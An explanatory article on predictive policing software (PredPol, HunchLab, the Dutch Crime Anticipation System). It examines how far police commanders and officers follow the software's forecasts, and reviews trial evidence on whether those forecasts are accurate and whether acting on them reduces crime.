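# Why police commanders defer to computer-generated crime predictions when deploying officers

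## What does a crime forecast tell a captain, and what does the captain decide?

Predictive policing uses computer-generated estimates of where and when crime is likely, or who is likely to be involved in it, to direct police. The term spread in the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD), began working with federal officials on forecasting crime from data, according to an overview by the R Street Institute, a US think tank. Robinson and Koepke found in *Stuck in a Pattern* (2016) that at least 20 of the 50 largest US police forces had used such a system by 2016. Police in Britain and the Netherlands have tried it too.

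The commander of a police district or station, a captain in many US cities, usually has to act on the forecast and decides where the district's or station's patrols go. Some captains send officers to the places marked on the map without looking further, while others don't open the software. Explaining either habit requires knowing what the software shows captains and how much they are free to decide.

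Some forecasts are about named people and help police decide whom to visit, warn or watch. Chicago's Strategic Subject List, for example, gave residents a score from 0 to 500 for their likelihood of shooting someone or being shot. The forecasts discussed here are about places, and they help a captain decide where to put a patrol car. Robinson and Koepke prefer "forecast" to "prediction" because these systems estimate general risk and do not foretell particular crimes, as the arithmetic below shows.

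### The captain's decision

A captain has less freedom to deploy officers than the rank suggests. *Investigation of the Department's Patrol Deployment Practices* (2014), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, documents how deployment worked in Los Angeles. The city had 21 police districts, which the LAPD calls Areas. Headquarters ran a program called Patrol Plan, which weighed 25 factors to calculate how many cars each Area needed to reach emergency calls within seven minutes. It then multiplied the number of cars by a staffing factor (5.38 for 12-hour shifts) to get the number of officers. Crime was not one of the 25 factors, though the department could separately move officers in response to crime patterns.

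Area commanders had to explain any shortfall, and some felt enough pressure to cheat. The inspectors found Areas logging officers as out in patrol cars when they were handing out radios in the equipment room or writing reports at the station.

Within that fixed number, a watch commander counted who had turned up at the start of each shift and assigned them at roll call to the front desk, equipment room, traffic or patrol. Once the cars were out, dispatchers sent them to calls. Staffing planners in Madison, Wisconsin, call the remaining time between calls "unobligated". Los Angeles has had a target for this time since 1988, which the City of Los Angeles (2025) restated as 40 percent of a patrol unit's time, or 24 minutes of each hour, for proactive policing. But the department told the inspectors in 2014 that it did not allocate cars to meet the target, partly because its gang, vice and narcotics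 units did proactive work every day.

The amount of free officer time a captain can direct differs from place to place. A consultant's study for the City of New Braunfels (2025), Texas, put it at 56 percent of officers' availability, against a recommended minimum of 45. A workforce study by the Chicago Police Department and a consulting firm describes proactive time as constrained and uneven across the city. In *Managing Police Patrol Time*, an older observation study from Baltimore, researchers rode along with officers and found that officers spent more than 75 percent of a shift on something other than dispatched calls. Supervisors, colleagues or citizens directed only 6 percent of that free time, and the supervisors' directions tended to be vague. So officers can have a good deal of free time with very little direction, which a map of likely crime locations can supply.

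In a hypothetical district, ten cars work a 12-hour shift and each is free for 40 percent of it, which leaves the captain 48 car-hours to assign. A forecast can affect only how the captain divides those hours. The captain could split them evenly among twenty marked places, giving each 2.4 hours. The captain could also use them to patrol a school where parents have complained about dealers, to cover a street where detectives are watching a burglar, or to let officers patrol where they choose.

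### Hot spots

Police had ways of deciding where to use spare patrol time long before they had forecasting software. One was to find hot spots, which are small areas where recorded crime has clustered in the past. The simplest method is to lay a grid over the district, count the crimes in each square over some number of days, and rank the squares by count.

The length of that period strongly affects which places stand out. Crime analysts in Los Angeles worked largely from seven-day maps, a practice officers called "cops on the dots". For a foot patrol experiment in Philadelphia, researchers counted three years of crime and gave the latest year a weight of 1, the year before 0.5 and the year before that 0.25. A corner with ten crimes last year, eight the year before and four the year before that would score 10 + 4 + 1 = 15. A long count finds places with chronic trouble but is slow to show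 anything new, while a seven-day count shows new trouble at once but also picks up a lot of chance variation.

One crime raises the risk of another nearby for a while, a pattern criminologists call a near repeat. The criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe said at a workshop, summarised by the National Academies in *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024), that two weeks after a shooting in Philadelphia, another shooting within 400 feet was 33 percent more likely. The designers of PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, which became the most widely used forecasting software in the United States, set out to combine a place's long-term risk and the added risk from recent crimes in a single number.

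### PredPol: a background rate and a fading boost

The method comes from the study of earthquakes. Seismologists divide quakes into background events and the aftershocks that they set off. Mohler et al. (2011), in *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime*, applied the same division to burglaries, treating some as the product of a place's standing risk and others as aftershocks of a recent burglary close by. The version that the LAPD tried out appears in full in a paper by Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, several of whose authors held a financial stake in the company. They cut each police district into boxes of 150 by 150 metres and gave every box a rate of expected crimes per day:

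rate = μ + Σ θω·exp(−ω·days since the crime)

The first term, μ, is the background rate, which is high if the box has had many crimes over the past year. The sum adds a boost for each earlier crime in the same box. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω sets how fast the boost fades.

In a hypothetical box with μ = 0.02 a day, θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1, a burglary two days ago gives a boost of 0.2 × 0.1 × exp(−0.2), or about 0.016, which raises the rate to about 0.036 a day. The table compares that box with some others.

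| Invented box | Background rate | Boost | Rate per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary street, no recent burglary | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Same street, one burglary two days ago | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.036 |
| Same street, one burglary thirty days ago | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| Busy block, no recent burglary | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |

The burglary has nearly doubled the risk on the street, but the chance of another there in the next 24 hours is still only about 3.5 percent, or one in 28. Twenty such boxes on a captain's map would have about 0.7 burglaries a day in total, and on roughly half of all days none of them would have one. The invented street is also riskier than average. In the LAPD's Southwest Division, which covers some 1,500 boxes, police recorded about eight burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars a day during the trial, so the average box went about six months between such crimes.

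The software estimates μ, θ and ω from past crimes, so nobody enters them by hand. It starts with a guess for all three and uses it to calculate how likely each past crime is to be an aftershock. If a second burglary had happened today in the box above, the background would account for 0.020 of the 0.036, so the software would count the new burglary as 55 percent background and 45 percent aftershock. After doing this for every crime, it recalculates the three quantities from those shares, and it repeats the two steps until the numbers barely change.

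During the trial, the software ran at four in the morning on the previous 365 days of data, ranked all the boxes, and mapped the top twenty for each shift. Patrol commanders logged on, printed a report with the map and the nearest cross streets, and had it handed out at roll call. Officers were to use their available time to "get in the box". Some of the settings were judgement calls. The researchers chose 150 metres for the boxes because that was the size of a city block in one of the divisions, and they call the choice of 365 days subjective. By 2019 the city's inspectors wrote that PredPol analysed ten years of crime data, so the product, or at least its description, had changed.

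A box on the map means that the place ranks in the top twenty, and the map has twenty boxes whether the day is quiet or bad. The busy block and the freshly burgled street look the same on it, although a captain might want to treat them differently. The map is also fairly stable. In Southwest Division, 97 percent of one day's boxes were there again the next day, and three-quarters were still there after fifteen days. A captain who has run the same district for years would probably recognise most of them.

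### The Dutch system: from 47 variables to a colour

The Dutch national police built their own software, the Crime Anticipation System, partly to avoid handing sensitive data to an outside company. *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) describes how it worked. The data scientists divided the country into squares with sides of about 125 metres and used three years of data for each square, with a snapshot every two weeks. Each snapshot held 47 predictive variables. Nineteen described the population, such as the number of one-parent households, the average house price and the average age. The other 28 described crime, such as the days since the last burglary and the number of burglaries in the past two weeks. The designers left out data about individuals to limit profiling. Each snapshot also recorded whether the crime in question happened in the two-week period,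 which was the outcome the system learned to predict.

The software then fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. It gives each variable a weight, multiplies, and adds everything up to a score z, which a formula turns into a probability between 0 and 1:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

A square with a score of −3 has a probability of about 0.05. If a new burglary raises the score by 1, to −2, the probability rises to about 0.12. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the probabilities best match what happened in the three years of snapshots.

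Users did not see the probabilities. The designers set thresholds that determined whether a square appeared on the map and in which colour, with darker colours for higher risk. With an invented threshold of 0.10, the square in the example goes from blank to coloured after the burglary, but with one of 0.15 it stays blank, even though the risk is the same. The forecasts came out weekly, for four-hour blocks of the coming week, and covered offences such as burglary, car theft and robbery. Station commanders, whom Waardenburg calls police managers, used them to schedule tasks and people, mostly through summaries that intelligence officers prepared.

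A captain who wonders why PredPol chose a box can find part of the answer in the recent crime reports for that block. Explaining a forecast is harder when the model uses 47 variables. In principle, a logistic regression is among the easier models to interpret, because each variable has one weight and anyone with access can list the weights. But Waardenburg found that, in practice, the size of the data and the number of forecasts kept even the data scientists from following the reasoning behind a given square, and the users saw only the colours.

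Neither system's forecasts include a cause, a suspect or a course of action. LAPD commanders in the trial left tactics to the officers in the cars. At the National Academies workshop, Nancy La Vigne, then director of the US National Institute of Justice, urged police to pay attention to what officers do at a forecast location, since more enforcement there can reduce community trust and public safety.

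### Four meanings of "using" a forecast

When a police force says it uses crime forecasting, it may mean that it has acquired the software, that captains see the output, that captains use the output to allocate officers, or that officers go to the places it identifies. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the next one on the list.

Acquiring the software may not commit anyone to anything, and it can be free, as PredPol was for the LAPD by 2019. Even when the system works, a commander may not look at it. Waardenburg reports that the Dutch managers never really looked at the map themselves. A captain can also study the map and then spend the spare hours elsewhere, and officers ordered to visit a box may get stuck on calls.

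The last stage, patrol visits to the forecast boxes, is the easiest to measure but also the easiest to misread. For its *Review of Selected LAPD Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General examined a month of vehicle-location data and found that about 74 percent of visits to PredPol boxes lasted less than a minute. The most visited box, with 458 visits, contained a police building, so the forecast had little to do with the cars being there.

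### Deference and warranted trust

Deference means letting the forecast settle a deployment decision without weighing it against other evidence. It belongs to the third of those stages, when the captain allocates officers. Suppose a street is on the map because of four burglaries last week, detectives arrested the burglar on Sunday, and the captain sends a car there on Monday. The captain is deferring to the forecast if he or she never asked whether anything had changed. Sending the car is ordinary police judgement if the captain knew of the arrest but thought an accomplice was still at large. The patrol log is the same in both cases, so researchers who want to find deference have to watch commanders at work or give them test cases.

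Warranted trust is reliance that matches how accurate the forecast is for the decision at hand. Sending an idle car past a box with a 3.5 percent chance of burglary takes almost nothing away from other work, and may well beat driving around at random. Pulling two officers off a street where residents report nightly fights requires a much better reason than that same 3.5 percent.

A captain may defer to a forecast that happens to be good, and the officers will end up in sensible places although nobody checked it. The case is less clear when a captain has compared the forecast's boxes with crime reports for six months, found them useful, and now follows them routinely without weighing each one. That seems closer to warranted trust than to deference, as long as someone repeats the comparison from time to time.

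To defer to a computer, a captain must also know that one is involved. In the Los Angeles trial, analysts placed the boxes on some days and the algorithm placed them on others. The maps looked the same, and the commanders did not know who or what had placed the boxes. The trial could therefore compare the two ways of choosing places, but it could not test whether captains follow a box more readily because software drew it.

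## How closely do commanders and their officers follow the forecasts?

If captains send officers where the forecast indicates and officers comply, patrol cars should spend more time in a place when the software marks it than when it doesn't. This is hard to check because the software mostly marks places that police already visit often. A car may be in a marked place because the captain followed the forecast, or because everyone in the district already knows the place has a lot of crime. The best evidence for separating these explanations comes from Chicago, where the software chose the marked places partly at random.

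### Chicago's lottery

In 2017 the Chicago police began using forecasting software called HunchLab in six of the city's most violent districts. It divided the city into boxes of about 300 by 300 metres and estimated the risk of homicides, shootings, robberies and assaults in each box for the next eight-hour shift. It weighted each type of crime by its estimated cost to society and combined them into one score per box. It then randomly selected four boxes in each beat (a patrol area) to show officers on a map. Boxes with higher scores were more likely to be selected, but could still be left off the map for a shift. Commanders were supposed to tell officers to spend an extra 10 to 15 minutes in the nearest box on the map when they weren't answering calls.

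Kapustin, Neumann and Ludwig (2022), in *Policing and Management*, used the lottery to measure how far each district acted on the display. Suppose the software shows a box on Tuesday but not on Wednesday, and the box is equally risky on both days. A captain who relies on local knowledge will have it patrolled about equally on both days, while one who follows the map will have it patrolled more on Tuesday. The average difference over thousands of such pairs is the extra patrol time that the display caused. It excludes time that officers would have spent there anyway because their own judgment agreed with the forecast.

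The shown boxes were riskier on average than the others, so the researchers matched each one with an unshown box that had similar odds in the same week. Often the match was the same box on another day. They didn't have the lottery's exact odds, so they estimated each box's odds from how often it had come up before. The 36,024 lotteries between mid-May and the end of October 2017 produced 34,884 pairs. The researchers used GPS signals from police cars to count the minutes the cars spent in each box.

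| District | Minutes per shift in unshown boxes | Change when the software showed the box | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6th | 9.2 | +0.27 | No |
| 7th | 11.5 | +0.43 | Yes |
| 9th | 8.0 | +0.29 | Yes |
| 10th | 8.9 | +0.15 | No |
| 11th | 10.3 | +0.13 | No |
| 15th | 14.5 | −0.26 | No |
| All six | 10.1 | +0.20 | Yes |

Across the six districts, showing officers a box on the map added 12 seconds to the roughly ten minutes they already spent patrolling it, an increase of 2 percent. The largest increase was 26 seconds, in the 7th district. If officers had made one extra ten-minute visit per shift to one of the four boxes in their beat, the average time per box would have risen by two and a half minutes. The method may miss some of the forecast's influence, since officers who saw a box on the map on Tuesday could have gone back on Wednesday out of habit. But an increase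 of only 12 seconds makes it very unlikely that captains were using the map to decide where spare patrol time went.

Kapustin and colleagues emphasise the differences between districts and treat them as a sign that some were better managed than others. The evidence for these differences is weaker than the evidence for the average effect. Their statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the display had no effect in any district, but it doesn't show that the effect differed between districts. The gap between the 7th and 11th districts is about 0.29 minutes, with a standard error of about 0.24, so it could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that the six districts' estimates vary about as much as they would if every district had responded equally.

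The researchers tested whether captains who ignored the map knew better than the software. If they did, extra patrol time in the boxes should have done less good in the districts where officers ignored them. The researchers found no such pattern in gunshots picked up by acoustic sensors, and concluded that some commanders, or their officers, were "simply not following the playbook". However, their estimates of how patrol time affected gunfire were very imprecise. Their best estimate was that one more minute in a box cut gunshot alerts by 22 percent, but the margin of error included both large falls and large rises. Some captains may have had good reasons that don't show up in these data.

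The lottery measures only the last of the four stages of use, whether officers go to the boxes. It tracked cars, not commanders, so a captain could have passed on every box at roll call to officers who then drove somewhere else. Other evidence in the same paper suggests that Chicago's commanders have some influence over what patrol officers do. The researchers tested whether crime and police activity in a district changed when its commander did, by checking whether the true order of past commanders explained the records better than shuffled orders. The true order was clearly better at explaining street stops and traffic stops, but not arrests as a whole. Since commanders seem able to change how often officers stop people, the weak response to the map probably wasn't all due to officers ignoring orders.

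### The reform around the forecasts

Chicago adopted HunchLab as part of a larger reform. After homicides rose by 58 percent in 2016, the city set up Strategic Decision Support Centers, planning hubs inside district stations. Each of these districts got a civilian crime analyst, gunshot sensors, more street cameras with easier software for watching them, and phones for officers, but no extra officers. At a daily briefing, the commander went over crime patterns, reviewed the previous day's patrol missions and ordered new ones.

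Kapustin and colleagues estimate that the six districts had 32 percent fewer shooting victims in the first month than they would have had without the centres. The estimated reduction was 21 percent over the first three months and 3 percent over six, and there was none over eleven. The paper's introduction also gives the 32 and 21 percent figures for violent felonies, but its detailed results show reductions in violent felonies of only 10 percent in the first month and 8 percent over the first three.

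These falls can't be credited to the forecasts, because the analysts, cameras, sensors, briefings and forecasts all came in together. The lottery data also miss the three months in which shootings fell most, because they begin in mid-May. The 11th district had an estimated 55 percent fall in shooting victims in its first month, although its cars showed no clear response to the map that summer. The researchers were also not fully independent, because their research centre, the University of Chicago Crime Lab, supplied the first analysts until the city could hire its own.

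In the paper's most detailed story of a commander using data, the commander of the 7th district asked the analyst whether there was a pattern in stolen cars, which people often use in shootings. The analyst found that 18 cars stolen in the neighbouring district had all turned up near one intersection. The commander sent extra patrols there, and they arrested someone with a long record of car theft and a link to an unsolved quadruple homicide. The story involves no forecast, and the commander used the data to help answer a question rather than deferring to it.

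### Shreveport: two commands with the same kind of map

The Chicago data show where cars went but not what commanders were thinking. A smaller trial, which ran in Shreveport, Louisiana, from June to December 2012, is more useful for that. RAND, a US research organisation, described it in its *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014) as the first published randomised trial of predictive policing. Its researchers interviewed captains, lieutenants, detectives and patrol officers over two years, sat in on several roll calls and went on five ride-alongs. This let them follow the forecast through the last three stages, from the commander to the patrol car.

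Six of the city's 13 districts took part. The police department randomly split four high-crime districts evenly between a group that would get forecasts and one that would not, and did the same with two lower-crime districts. A logistic regression, the same kind of model that the Dutch police used, estimated the chance of at least one property crime in each 400-by-400-foot square over the next month. It used seven variables, including recent property crime, vandalism, calls about disorder, and whether people on probation or parole lived there. The map showed squares with a predicted chance of 40 to 60 percent in orange and those above 60 percent in red.

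Both groups of districts could pay officers overtime for special operations against property crime. The forecast districts were supposed to run these operations in the coloured squares, while the control districts continued to run them where crimes had recently clustered. The trial therefore compared two ways of choosing places for hot-spot policing.

The plan was for commanders to meet monthly and agree on what to do in the squares. The meetings never happened. The project's staff didn't have permission to tell district commanders how to use the predictions, and each command made up its own approach.

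One command ran two of the forecast districts, which RAND calls A and B. The lieutenant and a crime analyst usually chose the day's squares together, weighing the forecast against recent crimes and calls and where the teams had just been. They sent out two cars with two officers in each and kept them off routine calls. The officers stopped people for minor violations, such as walking in the road beside an empty pavement, and politely asked them about burglaries in the area. They arrested those with warrants and some with serious records.

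In District C, under a different command, the lieutenant handed out the maps and pointed to target squares. Officers patrolled alone and still had to answer calls. The commander thought the drug trade caused the district's crime, so officers looked for drugs and truants, even though the maps forecast burglary and theft.

Both commands sent their overtime patrols to coloured squares, as the trial required, but neither followed the map alone. In A and B, the forecast was one of three factors in deciding where to patrol. The commander in C used it to decide roughly where to send officers, but relied on a personal theory of crime to decide what they did there. The commander also complained that a monthly forecast wasn't very predictive, and that without better timing the operations would become ordinary hot-spot patrols. During a ride-along in A and B, officers looked at a newly printed map and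 said they already knew where the hot spots were. They valued the focused patrols more than the maps. After two months of requests from officers, the analysts began adding the latest crimes, suspicious activity and field interviews to the map every day, which let commanders check the forecast against this information.

The effort didn't last. The table gives the overtime hours that officers spent on the project.

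| Month, 2012 | Districts A and B | District C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 906 | 243 | 1,149 |
| July | 886 | 430 | 1,316 |
| August | 883 | 261 | 1,144 |
| September | 364 | 46 | 410 |
| October | 367 | 51 | 418 |
| November | 394 | 52 | 446 |
| December | 263 | 88 | 351 |

Holidays, illness and injuries explain much of the drop in Districts A and B. In District C, officers could get more attractive overtime elsewhere, and in summer there weren't enough cars with air conditioning. Some also felt that driving to another hot spot to ask questions wasted time and fuel because it didn't add to their arrest numbers. All of this could happen without anyone deciding that the forecasts were wrong. Following a forecast takes officers and cars, and when those ran short, patrols in the squares were among the activities cut.

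Compared with the same months of 2011, property crime fell by about 40 crimes per district in the forecast group and about 24 per district in the control group. The difference of 16 crimes had a standard error of 54, so there was no statistical evidence that the forecast maps reduced crime more than the usual ones.

The trial had little chance of detecting an effect on crime. With three districts in each group and seven months of data, its statistical tests had a power of between 0.1 and 0.3, meaning that they would have detected a real effect only 10 to 30 percent of the time. Researchers usually aim for at least 80 percent. Crime in the forecast districts would have had to fall by around 30 percent for the trial to detect the change reliably. The null result therefore doesn't show that the forecasts were useless, or what would have happened if commanders had followed them consistently,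 since the commanders responded in different ways and did less over time.

RAND also looked at the first four months separately and found that crime in A and B had fallen 35 percent relative to their control districts, while C had no significant change. The heavier effort in A and B may not explain the drop, because the gap was largest in September, when the hours there had already fallen by more than half, and gaps of similar size had appeared between the two groups of districts in earlier years. RAND sees the finding as a reason to run more trials and draws no conclusion about cause.

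### Why patrol officers resist

A captain's decision to follow a forecast means little if the officers on patrol disagree with it. A trial in Philadelphia in 2015 and 2016 used HunchLab to pick three 500-foot squares in each police district for every shift it covered, first for property crime and then for violent crime. In some districts, a marked or unmarked car had to stay in or near the squares. *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft* (2019), by Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher, draws on notes from just over 100 eight-hour ride-alongs in these districts. The notes record conversations and events on patrol, not formal interviews, and are mostly about patrol officers, with some about supervisors.

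Many officers thought the software was bad at predicting crime. One pair complained that nearly the same squares had come up three nights in a row without any violent crime in them. A homicide had happened a block or so outside one of the squares, and the officers expected the map to change in response because they knew that one shooting can lead to another nearby, but it hadn't. These complaints are a poor guide to the software's accuracy. Even a good forecast mostly marks squares where nothing happens during the shift, so officers had plenty of chances to see it appear to fail. The researchers knew of no case in which officers came across a predicted crime in progress, so officers had almost no chance to see the forecast succeed.

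Other officers rejected the whole idea. Supervisors asked the researchers, "Do you really think you can predict something using a computer?" One officer told them to ask street officers where to put the squares, because "they know where crime is". Ratcliffe and colleagues quote a similar account from a Los Angeles captain, who had told the sociologist Sarah Brayne that officers typically respond to such information by saying they have worked the area for ten years and could have named the intersection themselves.

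Yet the Philadelphia officers generally accepted ordinary crime maps, which used the same data. One supervisor invited the researchers to look at the district's maps "to see where crime really happens". Ratcliffe and colleagues suggest that officers can interpret a map of past crimes themselves, while a forecast seems to replace their interpretation. The officers may also have accepted the crime maps because nobody had ordered them to sit in one spot because of them.

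Officers in the dedicated cars didn't have to answer calls outside their squares, and some hated this because they could hear calls about guns and fights on the radio and felt they were leaving the work to their colleagues. The rules did allow them to back up another officer who asked for help, but early in the trial many didn't realise this. The department had added no cars for the project, and one supervisor who was struggling to staff the squares said that a senior officer had promised cars and overtime that never came.

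Some officers liked the assignments. One who had worked in the same district for years was surprised to find streets there that she had never patrolled. Others said that quiet squares gave them time to talk to residents, who told them useful things about recent crimes. Like the officers in Shreveport, they valued the time in the area whether or not the forecast was any good.

The Philadelphia notes cover the last stage of use, but they can't show whether captains defer to the forecasts. The trial's design fixed the number of squares and the type of car in advance, so the district's commander had little left to decide. The paper reports little about commanders. Ratcliffe heard of "questionable mid-level command support" during the trial, and the paper describes the department as tolerant of the research but not enthusiastic.

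Brayne and Christin (2021), in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, found more deliberate resistance. They did fieldwork in a large urban police department and a criminal court, and saw similar reactions in both. Police and legal professionals resented the algorithms because they feared that their skills would no longer be needed and that managers would watch them more closely. They dragged their feet and obscured the data that the systems relied on. The fieldwork covers the period after a department has bought the software and wants its staff to act on it. It is mainly evidence about the people given the technology, not about captains choosing where to send them.

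Officers' fear of surveillance has some basis, because supervisors can use the same GPS signal that researchers use to count the minutes officers spend in a box. Brayne's book *Predict and Surveil*, based on interviews, ride-alongs and observation with the LAPD from 2013 to 2018, describes officers' attempts to resist monitoring by management, according to the Impact of Social Sciences Blog's *Book Review* (2020). Criminal Legal News' *New Book Scrutinizes Data-Driven Policing* reports that police unions objected to systems that track officers' movements. It also quotes a sergeant who told Brayne that the new technology looked impressive but was "completely worthless", though the sergeant was talking about the department's data technology in general and only loosely about forecasts.

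Foot-dragging by officers makes it harder to tell from patrol records whether a captain follows the forecast. If officers ignore the boxes, their captain may be ignoring the forecast too, or may be following it completely but unable to get them to go along. Officers who make a show of compliance can also obscure the data, making a district look more obedient than it is.

Brayne and Christin argue that predictive technology preserves discretion but moves it to less visible parts of the organisation, where it is harder to hold anyone accountable. In a mild version of this in Shreveport, the crime analyst chose the squares alone when the lieutenant in A and B wasn't available. A similar shift may explain how Dutch police managers could follow advice based on forecasts without looking at the map. A study that only counts patrol minutes could easily miss this kind of deference.

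### Chicago's list of people

Captains have also received forecasts about people, and in one early case it was even less clear how to use the forecasts. In 2013 the Chicago police tried the first version of their Strategic Subject List, which named the 426 people they considered most at risk of gun violence. They referred these people to local commanders, who were to arrange some kind of preventive action. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, compared people on the list with similar people who weren't, interviewed police leaders, and observed CompStat meetings, where senior police question commanders about crime in their districts.

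People on the list were no more or less likely than the others to become victims of a homicide or shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for one. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers may have used the list to find leads for closing shooting cases, which was not its purpose. If so, those officers did act on the forecast, unlike the officers in most of the Chicago patrol cars four years later.

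The comparison begins at the second stage, when commanders received a list, and ends with arrests and shootings. It does not measure how many commanders arranged preventive action or how carefully they considered each name. A list of people may be easier to act on than a map, because a detective with an open case can look up a name, while a box on a map doesn't identify anyone to look for. Uncritical use of a list is also more serious, because police who wrongly treat a risk score as a lead may arrest someone, whereas a captain who wrongly trusts a prediction box sends a car to a quiet street for some time.

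## Are the forecasts accurate enough to deserve trust, and could a captain tell?

A captain who follows a forecast because it picks places better than other methods do is acting sensibly. Deference needs a special explanation only when it exceeds what the forecast's accuracy warrants. Good evidence on accuracy is scarce. The R Street Institute cites a 2024 review that screened 161 studies of place-based prediction and found only six that met the highest standard, which required a randomised field test that accounted for crime moving elsewhere.

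### Software against crime analysts

The most favourable result comes from a trial that Mohler and colleagues ran in Los Angeles and Kent, England, between 2011 and 2013. Five of the paper's seven authors held stock in PredPol, including two who founded the company. The remaining two authors worked for the police forces that took part.

Part of the trial measured accuracy alone. The software and a crime analyst separately placed 20 boxes for each 12-hour shift, and the researchers counted how many crimes fell inside them. They scored only boxes that officers hadn't received, so that patrols couldn't affect the result. The analyst in Kent spent three to four hours a day on the task and relied mainly on where prolific offenders lived and spent their time. The Los Angeles analysts spent up to two hours a day and mostly put their boxes on clusters of recent crimes.

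The table shows the share of target crimes, such as burglary and car theft, that fell inside the boxes. It includes results for 20 boxes placed by two simpler methods, counting the past week's crimes in each square and choosing squares at random.

| Area | Software | Analyst | Seven-day count | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
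| Southwest Division, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

The software correctly predicted between 1.4 and 2.2 times as many crimes as the analysts did, and the difference was statistically significant in all three areas. It still missed 95 percent of the crimes in Southwest Division, though its boxes covered only 1.3 percent of the land there.

The analysts were a weak benchmark for the software, because none of them did measurably better than the seven-day count, which a computer can produce in seconds. A map of the past year's crimes would have been a harder test, but the trial didn't score one. The software used a year of data and moved few of its boxes from one day to the next, so a one-year map might have marked many of the same places.

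Mohler and colleagues point to earlier tests on past data in which statistical models beat standard hot-spot maps. But *Spatiotemporal crime prediction in Northern Ireland*, a thesis that compared three techniques, found that one based on hot-spot mapping was the most accurate when used alone, for every type of crime. The software probably beats a hurried analyst, but it's much less clear that it beats a good hot-spot map.

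### Officers' own predictions

Captains who distrust the software can fall back on what they and their officers know about the district. For *Evidence vs. Professional Judgment in Ranking “Power Few” Crime Targets*, researchers in Cambridgeshire, England, asked 123 officers to name the ten streets with the most crime in their area, without looking at maps or records. Three years of crime reports showed that 77 percent of the officers' answers were wrong. Officers who had served longer were no more accurate, and neither were those who were more confident.

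The test was harsh, because listing the street that ranked eleventh counted as a mistake. Many officers listed Crabtree, a group of cul-de-sacs in Peterborough. It ranked only 44th, but it had 186 recorded crimes in three years, so a patrol there would hardly have been wasted. Even so, a captain who relied on these officers' lists would have missed most of the worst streets.

Macbeth and Ariel found something similar in Northern Ireland, where police drew maps called Waymarkers to guide deployment. The researchers compared these maps with statistical hot spots, the streets where records showed persistent crime. The hot spots predicted later incidents accurately, but the Waymarkers were "nearly always misplaced". Macbeth and Ariel conclude that police should use statistics to choose the places and their own judgement to decide what to do there.

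Officers in three British police areas had a fairly accurate idea of where burglaries had happened over the past year, but a poorer idea of where they had happened in the past two weeks. A forecast should therefore help most when it picks up recent changes. PredPol's map in Los Angeles was fairly stable, so it would have picked up few of them.

These studies compared officers' judgment with counts of past crime, not with forecasting software, so they give a captain good reason to consult a crime map but less reason to buy a forecast.

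### Whether patrols in the boxes prevent crime

An accurate map is useful to a captain only if sending officers to the marked places does some good. In the second part of their trial, Mohler and colleagues gave patrols in three Los Angeles divisions either the software's map or the analyst's, choosing at random each day. They then fitted a line to the daily records:

crimes that day = the division's usual level + β × minutes of patrol in the boxes

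On days with the software's map, there was roughly one fewer crime for every 1,000 minutes of patrol (β ≈ −0.00098). At average patrol levels, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have had 58, a fall of 7.4 percent. On days with the analyst's map, β was −0.00047, too small to distinguish from zero.

The data don't show that the software's patrols worked better than the analyst's. The two values of β differ by 0.00051, and the published standard errors imply a margin of error of about 0.00067 on that difference. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, two of whom founded PredPol, concede in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that the estimates are too imprecise to say that the software's patrols cut crime more.

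Patrol time was also not random. Busy days have more crime and leave officers less time to spare, so crime could be higher when patrol time was lower even if patrols prevented nothing. Comparing the days directly avoids this problem and shows almost no difference in Foothill Division, which had 346 target crimes on its 62 software days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. A 4 percent advantage would be about 14 crimes, too few to distinguish from chance. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, part of a catalogue of policing research, rates the trial "very rigorous" and its strategy "effective". These ratings seem fair for the accuracy test but generous for the evidence on patrols.

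Other trials have not confirmed an advantage over existing methods. The Shreveport trial found no detectable benefit over the usual maps. In Montevideo, Uruguay, a randomly chosen half of the precincts used American software while the rest relied on local analysts, and the trial found no significant difference in crime.

*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) tested what police should do with a forecast. This was the HunchLab trial whose patrol officers had complained about the squares. The researchers randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups. The first carried on as usual without the software. In the second, officers only heard at roll call where the squares were. The third and fourth also had a dedicated car, marked in one group and unmarked in the other. The table compares crime in and immediately around the squares with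 crime in the districts that carried on as usual.

| Type of patrol | Property crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Roll-call information only | +11% | +56% |
| Unmarked car | +13% | +4% |
| Marked car | −31% | +24% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For marked cars and property crime, the plausible range ran from a 73 percent fall to a 78 percent rise. The trial lasted three months for each type of crime, but the forecast areas in the five comparison districts had only 68 property crimes and 24 violent crimes during the experimental shifts. *Was the pope to blame?* uses four thought experiments to examine how a trial can lack statistical power when crimes are rare and the areas are tiny, and describes the experiment as one that "worked practically, but not statistically". With such a wide range, even the claim that it worked practically is hard to defend. The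 marked cars look promising, but a captain couldn't count on a 31 percent fall in property crime.

The roll-call result matters to a captain because reading out the predicted squares is the way of using a forecast that takes the fewest resources, and it showed no benefit. But the trial wasn't a fair test of the software. The software had to pick three squares in every district, even the quiet ones. The researchers also allowed some random variation in the squares, because officers in another city had found it boring to keep returning to the same ones.

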